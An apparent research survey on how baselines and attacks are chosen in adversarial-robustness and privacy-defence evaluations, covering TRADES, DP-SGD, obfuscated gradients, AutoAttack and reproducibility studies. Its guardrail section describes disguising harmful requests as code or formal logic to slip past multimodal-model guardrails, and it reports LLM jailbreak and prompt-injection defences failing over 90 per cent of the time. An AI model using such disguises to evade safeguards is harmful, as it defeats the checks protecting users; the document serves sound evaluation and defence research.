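The released TRADES model understates what the method can do, which could mislead anyone who used it as a baseline. At a budget of 0.031, slightly below 8/255, that model scores 53.08 under AutoAttack. Self-adaptive training, a 2020 method, scores 53.34 with the same architecture, which appears to be a small improvement, but its developers used a weight decay of 0.0005. TRADES retrained with that value averages 54.28, almost a point higher than self-adaptive training.

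Running a baseline's original code does not guarantee a fair comparison. It avoids reimplementation mistakes, but it also keeps every setting the developers chose before better ones were known. New defences usually benefit from what the field has learned since, so the comparison tends to favour them.

Retraining can also make an old method look worse than it is. The released model for friendly adversarial training scores 53.51 under AutoAttack. In experiments that changed one setting at a time, Pang and colleagues trained models with the same architecture, stopping the training attack early but otherwise following their default recipe. These models scored between 49.4 and 50.2. The original recipe differed in other ways, including weight decay and length of training, so these experiments tested only the effect of stopping the attack early, and their scores shouldn't replace the released model's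 in a comparison table.

Researchers who retrain a baseline can guard against this by first trying to reproduce the original result with the original settings. Gowal and colleagues did so for two released models. Their retrained versions scored 52.91 against 53.38 for Rice and colleagues' model, and 59.45 against 59.47 for a TRADES model trained with extra images. Pang and colleagues came less close with TRADES, scoring 51.85 with its original weight decay and batch normalisation mode, against 53.08 for the released model. Only 1.2 points of their improvement is therefore a gain over the released model.

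Gowal and colleagues soon improved on these recipes. They trained more than 150 models and combined larger networks, a smoother activation function (the rule each neuron applies to its input) and averaging of the weights during training. They reached 57.20 per cent without extra data, up from 53.74 for the previous best, and 65.88 with it, up from 59.53. Averaging the weights, which takes little extra computing, helped the plain method as much as switching to TRADES did. By 2023 an adversarially trained model had reached the 70.72 shown in the ADBM comparison. A row labelled "adversarial training" could thus show anything from about 46 to 71 per cent on the same dataset with the same budget, depending on the recipe, network size and data.

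### A privacy baseline that was set up to lose

An overlooked setting weakened TRADES as a baseline. In research on membership inference, where an attacker tries to work out whether a record was in the training data, authors weakened the baseline by holding it to a standard their own defences did not meet.

The usual baseline there is DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent. Ordinary training adjusts the model in the direction given by the gradients of a batch of records. DP-SGD first limits how far any one record can pull, by replacing its gradient g with

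g × min(1, C / ‖g‖),

where C is the largest length allowed. It then adds random noise to the sum. Since no record can have much influence and noise hides the influence that remains, the method comes with a proven limit on what an attacker can learn about any record. A number called ε expresses this limit, and a smaller ε means stronger protection. More noise lowers ε but also makes the model less accurate.

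Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, re-examined five defences that offer no such proof:

- HAMP trains the model to be less confident and randomises the confidence scores that it gives out.
- RelaxLoss stops the training loss from falling below a set level.
- SELENA trains many models on overlapping parts of the data, then trains a final model on their predictions, using for each record only the models that never saw it.
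- Data-free distillation trains the final model on synthetic images.
- Self-supervised learning does most of its training without labels. Nobody designed it as a defence against membership inference, but people have often studied its privacy.

None of the five original evaluations included a DP-SGD baseline with more than 80 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10. Aerni and colleagues say such baselines are weak because researchers tend to use the original version of DP-SGD, without later improvements, and add enough noise to get a meaningful guarantee, typically with ε at 8 or below. A defence that gives up provable guarantees for accuracy should be compared with DP-SGD on the same terms. Aerni and colleagues therefore reduced the noise until DP-SGD was accurate, which raised ε into the thousands and beyond, where the guarantee is almost meaningless.

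They reimplemented every defence and tuned the settings that control privacy to leak as little as possible while keeping at least 88 per cent accuracy. Leakage in the table is the share of training records that the attacker identifies while wrongly flagging at most 0.1 per cent of the others:

| Defence | Accuracy | Leakage, usual test | Leakage, new test |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAMP | 88.0 | 2.1 | 28.5 |
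| RelaxLoss | 88.6 | 2.2 | 74.1 |
| Self-supervised (SimCLR) | 88.1 | 5.8 | 40.6 |
| Self-supervised (MoCo) | 88.4 | 2.0 | 65.0 |
| Data-free distillation | 91.8 | 1.3 | 72.2 |
| SELENA | 92.9 | 6.8 | 52.7 |
| DP-SGD, medium accuracy | 88.3 | 0.7 | 2.7 |
| DP-SGD, high accuracy | 91.1 | 2.2 | 9.5 |
| DP-SGD, very high accuracy | 91.8 | 4.8 | 63.2 |
| None | 94.1 | 13.4 | 100.0 |

The usual test runs a standard strong attack on randomly chosen records. The new test runs it on 500 records made to be as exposed as the worst-protected ones in the dataset, such as images with the wrong label. Aerni and colleagues argue that people care whether an attacker can identify their own record, and that an average over everyone can hide this. They adapted the attack to HAMP and to self-supervised learning but left it unchanged for the other three defences, so for those three the whole increase comes from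 the choice of records.

In the "usual test" column, the well-tuned DP-SGD baseline leaks 0.7 per cent at 88.3 per cent accuracy, while the four models of similar accuracy leak between 2.0 and 5.8 per cent. Tuning the baseline properly would have been enough to overturn any claim that those four were better, even without changing the attack.

Data-free distillation is slightly more accurate than the high-accuracy DP-SGD model and leaks less under the usual test (1.3 against 2.2 per cent), so it would still have looked like the better defence. Under the new test it leaks far more (72.2 against 9.5 per cent). The conclusion in this case therefore depends on the stronger test as well as the stronger baseline.

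The new test also widens the gaps that appeared with the better baseline. RelaxLoss's leakage rises about 34-fold, while leakage from DP-SGD at similar accuracy rises only about fourfold. HAMP leaks the least of the five defences on the new test, but it still leaks ten times as much as that DP-SGD model, up from three times on the usual test.

The finding that DP-SGD beats all five defences is limited, because SELENA is more accurate than any of the DP-SGD models. When Aerni and colleagues pushed DP-SGD towards 92 per cent accuracy, it leaked 63.2 per cent, more than SELENA does at 92.9 per cent accuracy. They acknowledge this, and note that both leak too much for critical uses. Accuracy has to match closely in such a comparison, because DP-SGD's leakage rises more than sixfold for the last 0.7 points of accuracy. Researchers could therefore make DP-SGD look good or bad by changing the noise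 slightly.

The tuning was not entirely equal either. When the settings in HAMP's paper gave poor privacy, Aerni and colleagues searched a wider range, which favoured HAMP. They kept SELENA's published settings because it was unclear how those settings affect privacy, and its accuracy ended up almost 5 points above the accuracy floor. SELENA might have leaked less if it had been tuned to give up some of that accuracy. All the experiments used CIFAR-10, so DP-SGD may not do as well on other datasets.

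### The text that a guardrail reads

A rerun can also make a baseline look better than it is. *0%, 45%, or 99%* covers guardrails for models that read both text and images. In its experiments, the attacker disguises each harmful request, for example as a Python program for the model to complete. If a guardrail has an internal text slot, the evaluator can fill it with the disguised text, which is all a deployed guardrail would receive, or with the plain request from the benchmark.

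One such guardrail, ECSO, lets the model answer and then asks it whether the answer is harmful. If so, ECSO has the model describe the image in words and answer again from the description. WildGuard is a filter that blocks requests it judges unsafe. SemanticSmooth rewords the request several times and picks among the answers by majority vote. Against one model, InternVL3, with requests disguised as code, the attack success rates in per cent were:

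| Guardrail | No guardrail | Disguised text in slot | Plain request in slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 57 | 48 | 1 |
| ECSO | 50 | 48 | 12 |
| SemanticSmooth | 57 | 2 | 3 |

ECSO acts only when the user attaches an image, so its tests include an irrelevant image, and the no-guardrail figure it is compared with is slightly different.

WildGuard looks like the strongest baseline when these guardrails are given the plain request. When they are given the code-disguised text that an attacker actually sends, WildGuard and ECSO barely help and SemanticSmooth does far better. This reversal is specific to the code disguise. When the attacker rewrote requests in formal logic, WildGuard had the lowest attack success rate with either input, but its rate still rose from 1 per cent with the plain request to 25 per cent with the disguised text.

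The researchers tested each of ECSO's stages separately. They had predicted that the plain request would help most at the stage that judges whether an answer is harmful, but it made no significant difference there. Most of the effect came from the stage that writes the new answer. The plain request helped by replacing the attack with something the model could more easily refuse, rather than by making ECSO better at recognising the attack.

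Careful use of released code would not have prevented this. ECSO's reference implementation builds every stage from one prompt field and cannot record that the attacker's text differs from the underlying request. Anyone who adapts the code faithfully can therefore accidentally give the guardrail the plain request. An audit of four other code releases and a widely used benchmark found similar weaknesses but no other published result inflated in this way, and it is unknown how often this happens.

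Guardrail scores also include refusals by the model itself. When the harmful request appeared only as text inside an image, InternVL3 refused 91 of 100 requests behind a text-only guardrail and all 100 behind one that could read images. The text-only guardrail had blocked none of the requests and the other had blocked 99, yet the two would look similar in a table of refusal rates. Even if both are tested on the same model, the table also needs a row for the model alone or a count of the requests each guardrail blocked.

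### Equal tuning budgets and what they cost

An obvious remedy for badly tuned baselines is to give each defence the same tuning budget, measured in settings tried or computing time. Pang and colleagues' results for plain adversarial training show how much tuning can matter. With the three weight decays that published methods use, the same Wide ResNet scores 46.43, 48.72 and 52.19 under AutoAttack. The best score is about 3 points above the average of 49.1.

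Suppose a new defence is no better than the plain method and responds to weight decay in the same way. If researchers try all three values for the new defence but train the baseline with whichever value they happen to find, on average they will report a gain of 3.1 points, due entirely to tuning. The gain disappears if they try all three values for both.

Giving every defence the same number of tuning trials can favour those with fewer settings. With ten trials, researchers can test ten loss thresholds for RelaxLoss, which has one main privacy setting, but only about three values for each of HAMP's two settings. Equal computing time favours defences that train quickly. Researchers proposing a new defence have also usually tried many versions of it before the comparison, and the tuning budget reported in the final paper doesn't include that work.

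Using one recipe for every defence takes much less work than tuning each separately. Pang and colleagues recommend such a recipe for CIFAR-10. Its higher weight decay improved TRADES and two faster forms of adversarial training, the latter two by 1.1 and 1.4 points under AutoAttack. However, the same value made models with certain activation functions much worse, and they had to reduce it tenfold for those models. A shared recipe suits the method it came from, so a defence that needs different settings will look weaker than it is.

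Gowal and colleagues' training times suggest how long separate tuning can take. One of their smaller Wide ResNets took an hour and a half to train on 32 cores of Google's TPU chips, and they trained two models for each combination of settings. Testing ten combinations each for a new defence and six baselines would mean training 140 models, which would take 210 hours on the same hardware. Their largest network took four hours to reach its best accuracy, so the total for it would be at least 560 hours, or more than three weeks. Most university groups have far less hardware, and these estimates exclude the time needed to run the final attacks.

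Model selection is also noisy. Gowal and colleagues used only 1,024 validation images to choose between models, and with so few, a search over many similar settings will often pick one that scored well by chance instead of the best one.

Researchers with limited compute can concentrate on tuning the settings that most affect robust accuracy. In Pang and colleagues' experiments, weight decay, batch size and the choice of optimiser changed robust accuracy by 4 to 7 points, while most other settings changed it by less than one point. Tuning on a small network first saves time, but the results don't always carry over to a larger one. The same weight decay was best for Wide ResNets of two different widths, but a smoother activation function that added 1.5 points to TRADES on ResNet-18 added only 0.1 on a Wide ResNet.

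When even that takes too much compute, authors can test the released model and one carefully retrained version under the same attack, and use the higher score as the baseline. The retrained model scores higher for TRADES (54.28 versus 53.08), while the released model scores higher for friendly adversarial training (53.51 versus about 50).

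## Stronger attacks on published defences: reported against measured robustness

Retraining usually changes a baseline's robust accuracy by a few percentage points, but a stronger attack on the same model can reduce it to nearly zero. Between 2017 and 2020, researchers published four large re-evaluations in which they attacked existing defences and compared the results with the originally reported figures.

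### Ten detectors

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten detectors from the first seven papers that proposed detecting adversarial examples. They had to rebuild seven of the detectors because the code was not released, even on request.

Carlini and Wagner first attacked the classifier as if they did not know a detector was present. Even then, six of the ten detectors performed much worse than their inventors had believed. One of them, which uses the classifier's inner layers, caught 99 per cent of the images that simple attacks produced. Against a stronger attack, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81 per cent and wrongly flagged 28 per cent of ordinary images. They had trouble training it for this test, which may explain part of the drop, but their copy matched the original 99 per cent on simple attacks.

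Carlini and Wagner then designed an attack for each detector. Five of the ten detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two added more but only on simple datasets. They mostly measured robustness as the average size of the change an attacker needs, so their results can't be entered directly in a table of robust accuracy. On MNIST, an attacker needed an average change of 2.05 (in ℓ2 distance) without a detector. Kernel density estimation, which flags images whose internal features look unlike those of the training images in the same class, raised this to 3.81.

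Zhao and colleagues later chose kernel density estimation as a baseline because it had done best on MNIST in this study. That is a sensible reason if the new detector is for MNIST, but kernel density estimation failed completely on CIFAR-10, where the attacked image got a more normal score than the original in 80 per cent of cases. Dropout randomisation, which runs the network repeatedly with random neurons switched off and flags images on which the outputs disagree, held up best on CIFAR-10. The change to the image needed to evade it was about five times larger, though still too small to see. Carlini and Wagner considered it the only one of the ten detectors that they had not completely broken.

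One of the ten defences was missing a baseline as well as a strong test. It reduces each MNIST image to a few numbers before classifying it. With 25 numbers, the network was nearly three times as hard to fool as the same network with all 784 pixels. But that type of network is unusually weak, and almost any ordinary convolutional network with no defence was both harder to fool than the defended network and more accurate.

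### Obfuscated gradients

PGD and most other attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient of the classifier's loss. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that many defences worked by making this gradient useless. Adversarial examples still existed, but the usual attacks could no longer find them. They called this effect obfuscated gradients and described three forms:

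- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, often because the defence includes a step that jumps from one value to another instead of changing smoothly.
- Stochastic gradients vary from run to run because the defence is random, so a gradient from a single run is a poor guide.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients shrink to nothing or grow out of control, typically because the defence passes the image through a very long chain of computations.

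An attacker can get around each of these. For shattered gradients, Athalye and colleagues ran the defence unchanged but replaced the non-smooth step with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient. For random defences, they averaged the gradient over many runs. For long chains of computation, they rewrote the problem so that the attack could skip the chain.

To see how common obfuscated gradients were, Athalye and colleagues examined the defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. They left out two defences with proofs and one that claimed protection only against attackers without access. The remaining nine claimed to resist an attacker with full access. Seven of these relied on obfuscated gradients, and Athalye and colleagues defeated six completely and one partly. The other two used forms of adversarial training, and their claims held up.

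A stronger attack can reverse the ranking of two defences, as happened with thermometer encoding. This defence replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels a value of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A small change to the pixel either flips a digit or changes nothing, so an attack has no gradient to follow. Its inventors combined it with adversarial training and reported 80 per cent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, roughly 8/255. Athalye and colleagues reproduced this figure with the original attack, then reduced it to 30 per cent with their own. Plain adversarial training keeps 47 per cent at this budget, so adding the encoding made the model less robust. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to the weak attack used during training, which did not prepare the model for a stronger one.

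In the original thermometer paper, images altered to fool a different model reduced accuracy to 67 per cent, while the attack with full access to the defence reduced it only to 80 per cent. This was a warning that the full-access attack was failing, because an attacker with full access can do everything an attacker without it can.

Athalye and colleagues list four other signs of the same problem: a single-step attack beats an iterative one, random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed, a larger budget does not help the attacker, and an attacker with an unlimited budget still fails on some images. Authors choosing baselines can look for these signs in a published table without running any experiments. The signs would have revealed the problem in a 2019 defence based on error-correcting codes, whose reported accuracy was nearly 40 per cent at a budget of 0.5. With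 pixel values between 0 and 1, that budget lets an attacker turn every image into the same grey, so no classifier can truly score above about 10 per cent on ten equally common classes.

### Thirteen defences with adaptive attacks

By 2020, nearly all new defence papers included an adaptive attack. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) asked whether this had solved the problem. They picked thirteen defences from three leading conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Each had to illustrate a distinct idea, and when they expected two to fail in the same way, they took only one. They reported on every defence they initially selected, including any that proved hard to break.

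They circumvented all thirteen defences. The inventors of twelve replied and confirmed that the attacks worked. The table shows some of the gaps between reported and measured robustness from this study, and two from Athalye and colleagues (thermometer encoding and PixelDefend). All figures are per cent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and "AT" stands for adversarial training.

| Defence | Budget | Reported | Measured | Without the defence |
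|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with AT | 0.031 | 80 | 30 | 47 |
| PixelDefend | 0.031 | 46 | 9 | 0 |
| k-Winners-Take-All with AT | 8/255 | 50.0 | 0.16 | Over 40 |
| ME-Net with AT | 8/255 | 50 | 32 | Over 40 |
| Mixup inference | 8/255 | About 57 | 43.9 | 42.5 |
| Error-correcting codes | 0.031 | 57 | Under 5 | 0 |
| Ensemble diversity | 0.01 | 48.4 | 0 | Not given |

The last column matters most for choosing a baseline. Three of these defences were add-ons that seemed to improve adversarial training but actually made it less robust. k-Winners-Take-All, which keeps only the strongest signals in each layer of the network, removed almost all of its robustness. ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image, lowered its robustness by at least 8 points. An author who used any of the three in place of plain adversarial training would have had a weaker baseline.

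Mixup inference blends each image with others before classifying it with a model that was already robust. It appeared to add about 15 points of robust accuracy, but Tramèr and colleagues found that it added at most 1.4. They did not try longer attacks, which might have reduced the gain further. Readers could have seen how little the method added only if the table had listed the underlying model separately and both had been tested properly.

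Ensemble diversity trains several networks to disagree about the wrong classes. In its original paper, it had 30.4 per cent accuracy under attack at a perturbation budget of 0.02, against 27.8 per cent for a state-of-the-art adversarially trained model. Tramèr and colleagues thought this unlikely and noticed that the attacks had run for only ten steps. They used more and larger steps, added a second kind of attack, and reduced the ensemble's accuracy to zero at half that budget. The baseline was a good choice, but the ensemble beat it because ten steps were too few to break the ensemble.

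Some defences failed even though their papers showed no clear warning signs. Tramèr and colleagues found no clear red flags in the paper on The Odds are Odd, a detector reported to catch 71.4 per cent of attacks, but they evaded it every time. They expected another defence, built from adversarially trained detectors, to survive because its evaluation was so careful. Its robustness fell from a reported 55 per cent to 37 per cent, below that of ordinary adversarial training. The reported figure was too high because the inventors' attack was partly aimed at detectors that it did not need to fool.

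### What AutoAttack combines

Tramèr and colleagues designed each attack by hand, which few authors have time to do for every baseline. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack so that anyone could run a strong test without tuning it.

They blamed many inflated scores on PGD's fixed step size and its usual loss function, cross-entropy, which is almost flat when a classifier is very confident. If the correct class has a probability close to 1, the computer may round the gradient to zero, which leaves PGD without a direction to step in. A model can become this confident without becoming more robust. Multiplying all of its class scores by 1,000 changes none of its predictions, but makes it far more confident and so much harder for PGD to attack.

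AutoAttack runs four attacks:

- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss starts with large steps. It halves them when progress stalls and continues from the best image found so far.
- Auto-PGD with a new loss aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the label, again for nine wrong classes.
- Square Attack makes random changes and keeps those that help. It uses the model's output scores but no gradients, so obfuscated gradients don't stop it.

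The new loss is called the difference of logits ratio. If z_y is the score of the correct class, its basic form is

−(z_y − highest score among the other classes) / (highest score − third-highest score).

Multiplying every score by the same number scales the numerator and denominator equally, so the loss stays the same and a model gains nothing from being more confident. AutoAttack uses a variant that replaces the highest-scoring wrong class with the target class and adjusts the denominator.

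An image counts as correctly classified only if the model still classifies it correctly under each of the four attacks. Each attack fails badly on some models. The targeted Auto-PGD was the most reliable. It never left accuracy more than 12 points above the lowest that any of the four attacks reached, while the cross-entropy version left it up to 89 points above.

### How AutoAttack changed the ranking

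Croce and Hein tested over 50 models from 35 papers. They used the developers' own models where they could get them and otherwise retrained the defences with the released code. Some developers did not reply or could not supply a model, so their defences are missing.

AutoAttack gave a lower score than originally reported for all but one of the 49 deterministic models. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. For the exception, the two scores differed by 0.03 points, and the original evaluation had used an attack with 180 restarts. Croce and Hein also ran nine tests on randomised defences, and all nine scores were lower than reported, seven of them by more than 10 points.

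The largest comparable group is the 25 CIFAR-10 models tested at 8/255. These fall into two clusters. Sixteen lost less than 6 points, and the other nine lost between 11 and 40. An author who subtracted the average loss of 11.5 points from every reported score would therefore be wrong about nearly all of them. Here are the five with the highest reported scores, along with two others:

| Defence | Reported | Rank of 25 | AutoAttack | Rank of 25 |
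|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Xu, 2020 | 68.7 | 1 | 36.45 | 17 |
| Wang and Zhang, 2019 (first model) | 66.9 | 2 | 26.93 | 22 |
| Carmon and colleagues, 2019 | 62.5 | 3 | 59.53 | 1 |
| Zhang and Wang, 2019 | 60.6 | 4 | 36.64 | 16 |
| Wang and Zhang, 2019 (second model) | 58.6 | 5 | 29.35 | 21 |
| Qin and colleagues, 2019 | 52.81 | 13 | 52.84 | 5 |
| Plain adversarial training | 47.04 | 17 | 44.04 | 10 |

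Of the 25 models, 16 had reported a higher score than plain adversarial training, but only nine still beat it under AutoAttack. An author who chose the five models with the highest published scores as baselines would have picked four that are weaker than plain adversarial training. The model that its inventors had tested hardest, by Qin and colleagues, had a mediocre published score but was among the best under AutoAttack.

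The rank correlation between the reported and AutoAttack scores is only about 0.38, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. This is mostly due to five models with reported scores between 57 and 69 per cent, which lost 23 points or more under AutoAttack. Without them, the correlation is 0.94. Reported scores were a fairly good guide to the order of most defences but a very poor guide to the top of the list, where authors look for baselines.

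Zhang and Xu reported a score of 68.7 for their model, the top defence. Under Auto-PGD, an improved version of the standard attack, it scored 71.40 with the cross-entropy loss and 37.54 with the new loss. Even a careful author who reran the model using Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss could have concluded that the published number was sound.

AutoAttack also overestimates the robustness of some defences. It left an adversarially trained k-Winners-Take-All model with 18.50 per cent accuracy, whereas Tramèr and colleagues' hand-built attack left it with 0.16 per cent. Tramèr and colleagues say that AutoAttack only partly defeated two defences that they broke completely, and that it can't be applied directly to many others, such as detectors. But hand-built attacks aren't always stronger. For what appears to be ME-Net with adversarial training, Croce and Hein measured 26.3 per cent and Tramèr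 and colleagues 32 per cent, although they may have tested different versions. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and do not claim that it is the strongest possible attack.

### Weaker attackers

All these attackers had full access to the model, which real attackers often lack, so a defence that fails these tests might still be useful. In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues (2021) tested this possibility on nine recent defences, including four of the thirteen that Tramèr and colleagues had broken. The nine work in different ways, and most had appeared at leading conferences.

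Mahmood and colleagues trained every defence on the same data and, whenever possible, with the same basic network. They used CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. The attacker could not see inside the model. In the weaker of two scenarios, the attacker trained an ordinary classifier on the same data as a substitute for the defence, altered images to fool it, and tried those images on the defence. In the stronger one, the attacker could also query the defence and train the substitute to reproduce its outputs. Mahmood and colleagues gave this attacker between 1 and 100 per cent of the training data.

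They scored each defence by how much it improved on the same kind of network with no defence. Seven of the nine improved security by less than 25 per cent, which they call marginal, and these seven must include at least two of the four defences that Tramèr and colleagues had broken. So for at least some broken defences, little of the original claim holds even against a weaker attacker.

"Marginal" is a harsh word for some of these gains. A gain of just under 25 points would be large in most comparisons of defences, and here the baseline is an undefended model. But the tests may have been too easy. Tramèr and colleagues note that attacks transferred from another model typically succeed less than half the time, although a substitute that imitates the defence should do better. Mahmood and colleagues also left out attacks that rely on queries alone, because a little random noise can stop them.

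The study is a useful model for choosing baselines because it tests defences on the same data and networks, against the same attackers, so their results can be compared directly. However, its scores can't show whether a defence beats adversarial training.

### Language-model defences in 2025

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues found similar gaps when they retested twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The original evaluations of most defences gave attack success rates near zero, but in the retest the rate was above 90 per cent for most of them.

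Nasr and colleagues caution that their figures are not a ranking of the defences. If one defence fails 92 per cent of the time and another 97, the difference may come from the attacks. An author looking for a strong baseline therefore can't choose a defence just because it has the lowest failure rate. The retest does show that the near-zero rates originally reported are unsafe to copy.

### What retests can't establish

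None of these samples was random. Carlini and Wagner tested the earliest detectors, from a time when few people knew how to evaluate one. Athalye and colleagues covered nearly all the relevant defences at ICLR 2018, so their seven out of nine describes that conference fairly, but nine papers are too few for a precise estimate of the field. Tramèr and colleagues avoided duplicates and chose instructive cases. Their thirteen out of thirteen shows that peer review and an adaptive attack don't guarantee a correct score, but it doesn't mean that every defence published in 2020 was broken.

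"Broken" also covers very different results. The accuracy of k-Winners-Take-All fell to almost nothing, while the defence built from adversarially trained detectors kept 37 per cent. Tramèr and colleagues stress that they were testing the original evaluations, and that some of the underlying ideas may still have merit. One example is ME-Net, whose classifier is trained in the ordinary way on damaged and reconstructed images. Even without the reconstruction step, it kept about 10 per cent accuracy under attack, where a normal classifier would keep none. This small effect suggests that the training does something useful.

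One successful attack disproves a claim of robustness, but a defence that survives an attack has been shown to resist only that attack. Tramèr and colleagues add that for any given attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. The dummy-class defences that fool AutoAttack are an example. The more widely researchers use one test, the more likely they are to produce defences that suit it, even unintentionally.

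Only a proof limits how far a stronger attack can lower a defence's measured robustness. The most robust MNIST model in Croce and Hein's study scored 93.96 per cent under AutoAttack and had a proven minimum of 93.32 per cent, so a future attack could lower its score by at most 0.64 points.

### Whether a broken defence should stay in the table

Whether a weakened defence still belongs in a comparison depends on why it was included. If a paper claims to beat the best existing methods, it gains nothing from beating a defence that has fallen to about the level of an undefended model, such as error-correcting codes at under 5 per cent. If a defence falls below plain adversarial training when retested, as ME-Net did, plain adversarial training should replace it. Carmon and colleagues' model also lost 3 points under AutoAttack, but it came first of the 25, so it was the obvious baseline to keep.

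A broken defence is still a necessary baseline when the new defence builds on it. A paper that proposes a repaired version of thermometer encoding, for example, has to include results for the original to show that the repair works. The comparison is fair only if the paper tests both against the attack that broke the original, adapted to whatever the repair changed. Otherwise the repair may only have moved the operation that hides the gradient.

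Broken defences can also be used to check an attack. If an author's attack leaves the adversarially trained k-Winners-Take-All model with 50 per cent accuracy, when its true accuracy under attack is close to zero, the author knows that the attack fails against at least one kind of obfuscated gradient. An undefended model can't provide this check, because even a weak attack usually defeats it. A broken defence used this way should appear in a separate table, since readers might mistake it for a serious competitor among the baselines.

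If the claim concerns attackers without access to the model, a defence that failed against an attacker with full access may be a legitimate baseline. Its score then has to come from a test with the weaker attacker, such as Mahmood and colleagues' test, and the table should identify that attacker.

Carlini and colleagues' 2019 rule is to use the lowest known score, but the budgets have to be compatible. Robust accuracy can only fall or stay the same as the budget grows, because an attacker with a larger budget can still make every smaller change. A retested score is therefore a valid upper limit at the same budget or any larger one, but not at a smaller one. The ensemble that scored zero at 0.01 must also score zero at 8/255. EMPIR's inventors reported 13.5 per cent at a budget of 0.1, and Tramèr and colleagues measured 1.5 per cent at 0.031. A table at 0.1 should so list EMPIR at 1.5 per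 cent or less, although nobody retested it at that budget.

A defence's lowest known score can also change as new attacks appear. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes a program that combines AutoAttack's component attacks automatically instead of by hand. Such a tool may lower a baseline's score, so a table should name the attack and the source of each retested number. Listing the original figure beside it shows how far the score has fallen.

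Croce and Hein's results also suggest how large an advantage a new defence had over retested baselines when only its inventors had attacked it. Of the 25 CIFAR-10 models, 13 lost at least 4 points, so a new defence that led a retested baseline by 4 points would have had about an even chance of keeping its lead. The usual loss is probably smaller now that many authors run AutoAttack, but a lead of a few points is still weak evidence that the new defence is better until someone else has attacked it.

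## Attempts to reproduce published defences

Anyone who wants to attack an older defence again first has to get it running, and often they can't. One of the largest records of attempts to run published defences comes from AutoAdvExBench, a March 2025 benchmark that tests whether language models can break defences on their own. Carlini and colleagues tried to collect as many working implementations as possible for the benchmark.

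### From 1,652 papers to 46

They started with ten years of papers from a public preprint archive and narrowed the list in stages:

| Stage | Papers left | Method |
|---|---|---|
| All subjects | About 612,000 | Automatic download |
| Adversarial machine learning | Just over 10,000 | Simple text classifier |
| Possible defences | 1,652 | Labelling by a language model |
| Diverse defences with code | 211 | Search for a link to code, then reading by hand |
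| Defences that ran | 46 | Trying to run each one |

The 46 papers correspond to 40 code repositories and 51 implementations. Implementations outnumber papers because some papers propose several defences, and outsiders had written their own versions of others.

The number of papers fell from 1,652 to 211 partly because some had no link to code. Others weren't about defences, because Carlini and colleagues had told the language model to include doubtful cases, and others were too similar to a defence already on the list. The paper doesn't count each group separately, so its figures don't show how often authors release code and can't be compared with the 80 per cent of backdoor papers that do so.

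At the last step, only 46 of the 211 defences (22 per cent) ran. The rest failed mostly because of the outdated libraries and missing documentation already mentioned. Carlini and colleagues stress that they aren't claiming the other papers contain errors, since in many cases they couldn't recreate the software environment.

An author who only uses baselines with working code applies much the same filter. If whether a defence runs is unrelated to how good it is, the best of the 211 defences has a 78 per cent chance of not running, and there is a 29 per cent chance that none of the best five run. The filter may also favour some kinds of defence. Recent code is more likely to run than old code. Authors who document their code well may also test their defences more carefully, which would make the scores of defences that run more reliable than the rest, but nobody has measured this.

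For AutoAdvExBench, Carlini and colleagues kept only one or a few of the dozens of variants of adversarial training, because an attack that works on one will probably work on the others. Removing similar defences would suit a comparison table less well, because the variants can differ by many points in robust accuracy and an author looking for the strongest baseline needs to compare them.

Code that runs may still be a poor version of a defence. Carlini and colleagues warn that they may have used simplified versions or poorly chosen settings, so a successful attack on one of their 51 implementations doesn't prove that the defence itself is broken.

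### How often the code runs and the results match

Olszewski, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility*, checked whether papers' code ran and whether it reproduced the published results. They examined 744 papers that used machine learning, published at four leading security conferences between 2013 and 2022, of which 298 came with code. They spent at most an hour setting up or debugging each paper's code and trained models for up to ten hours. They counted a result as reproduced if it came within 5 per cent of the published figure.

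About 56 per cent of the code releases did not run, 20 per cent ran and gave the published results, and 4 per cent ran and gave different ones. The others ran but lacked an argument or an output needed for the comparison. One program was supposed to improve performance but printed only "DONE!". The paper puts the releases with missing arguments or outputs at 18 per cent, although its counts for the four conferences imply 22.

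By the conference counts, 59 releases matched their papers and 11 did not, so the published number was right about five times in six when researchers could check it. Being unable to check was a more common problem than finding a mismatch, and only about 8 per cent of the 744 papers had code that reproduced the published results.

These figures are only a rough guide to how often defences can be reproduced. Many of the 744 papers use machine learning for other purposes, such as detecting malware. An author with a strong reason to include a particular baseline would also spend more than an hour on it. But the 5 per cent margin is generous. For a robust accuracy of 50 per cent, it allows an error of at least 2.5 points, which is more than the gain reported for many new defences.

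Reimplementing a defence from its paper is often no easier. Olszewski and colleagues found that 267 of the 744 papers did not describe their hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, and another 165 described only some. Only 17 per cent of the code releases included a trained model, so authors who want to test a baseline would usually have to train it themselves.

A later study by much the same team, *Reproducibility in Applied Security Conferences* (Olszewski, Lu and colleagues, 2025), covers 2,009 papers from four other security conferences. The papers' code ran in 35 per cent of cases. Of the 324 papers on machine learning, 115 released code, of which 39 per cent ran. Across all subjects, the share of papers with code rose from 3 per cent in 2013 to 50 per cent in 2023, and the share with code that ran rose from under 1 per cent to 21 per cent.

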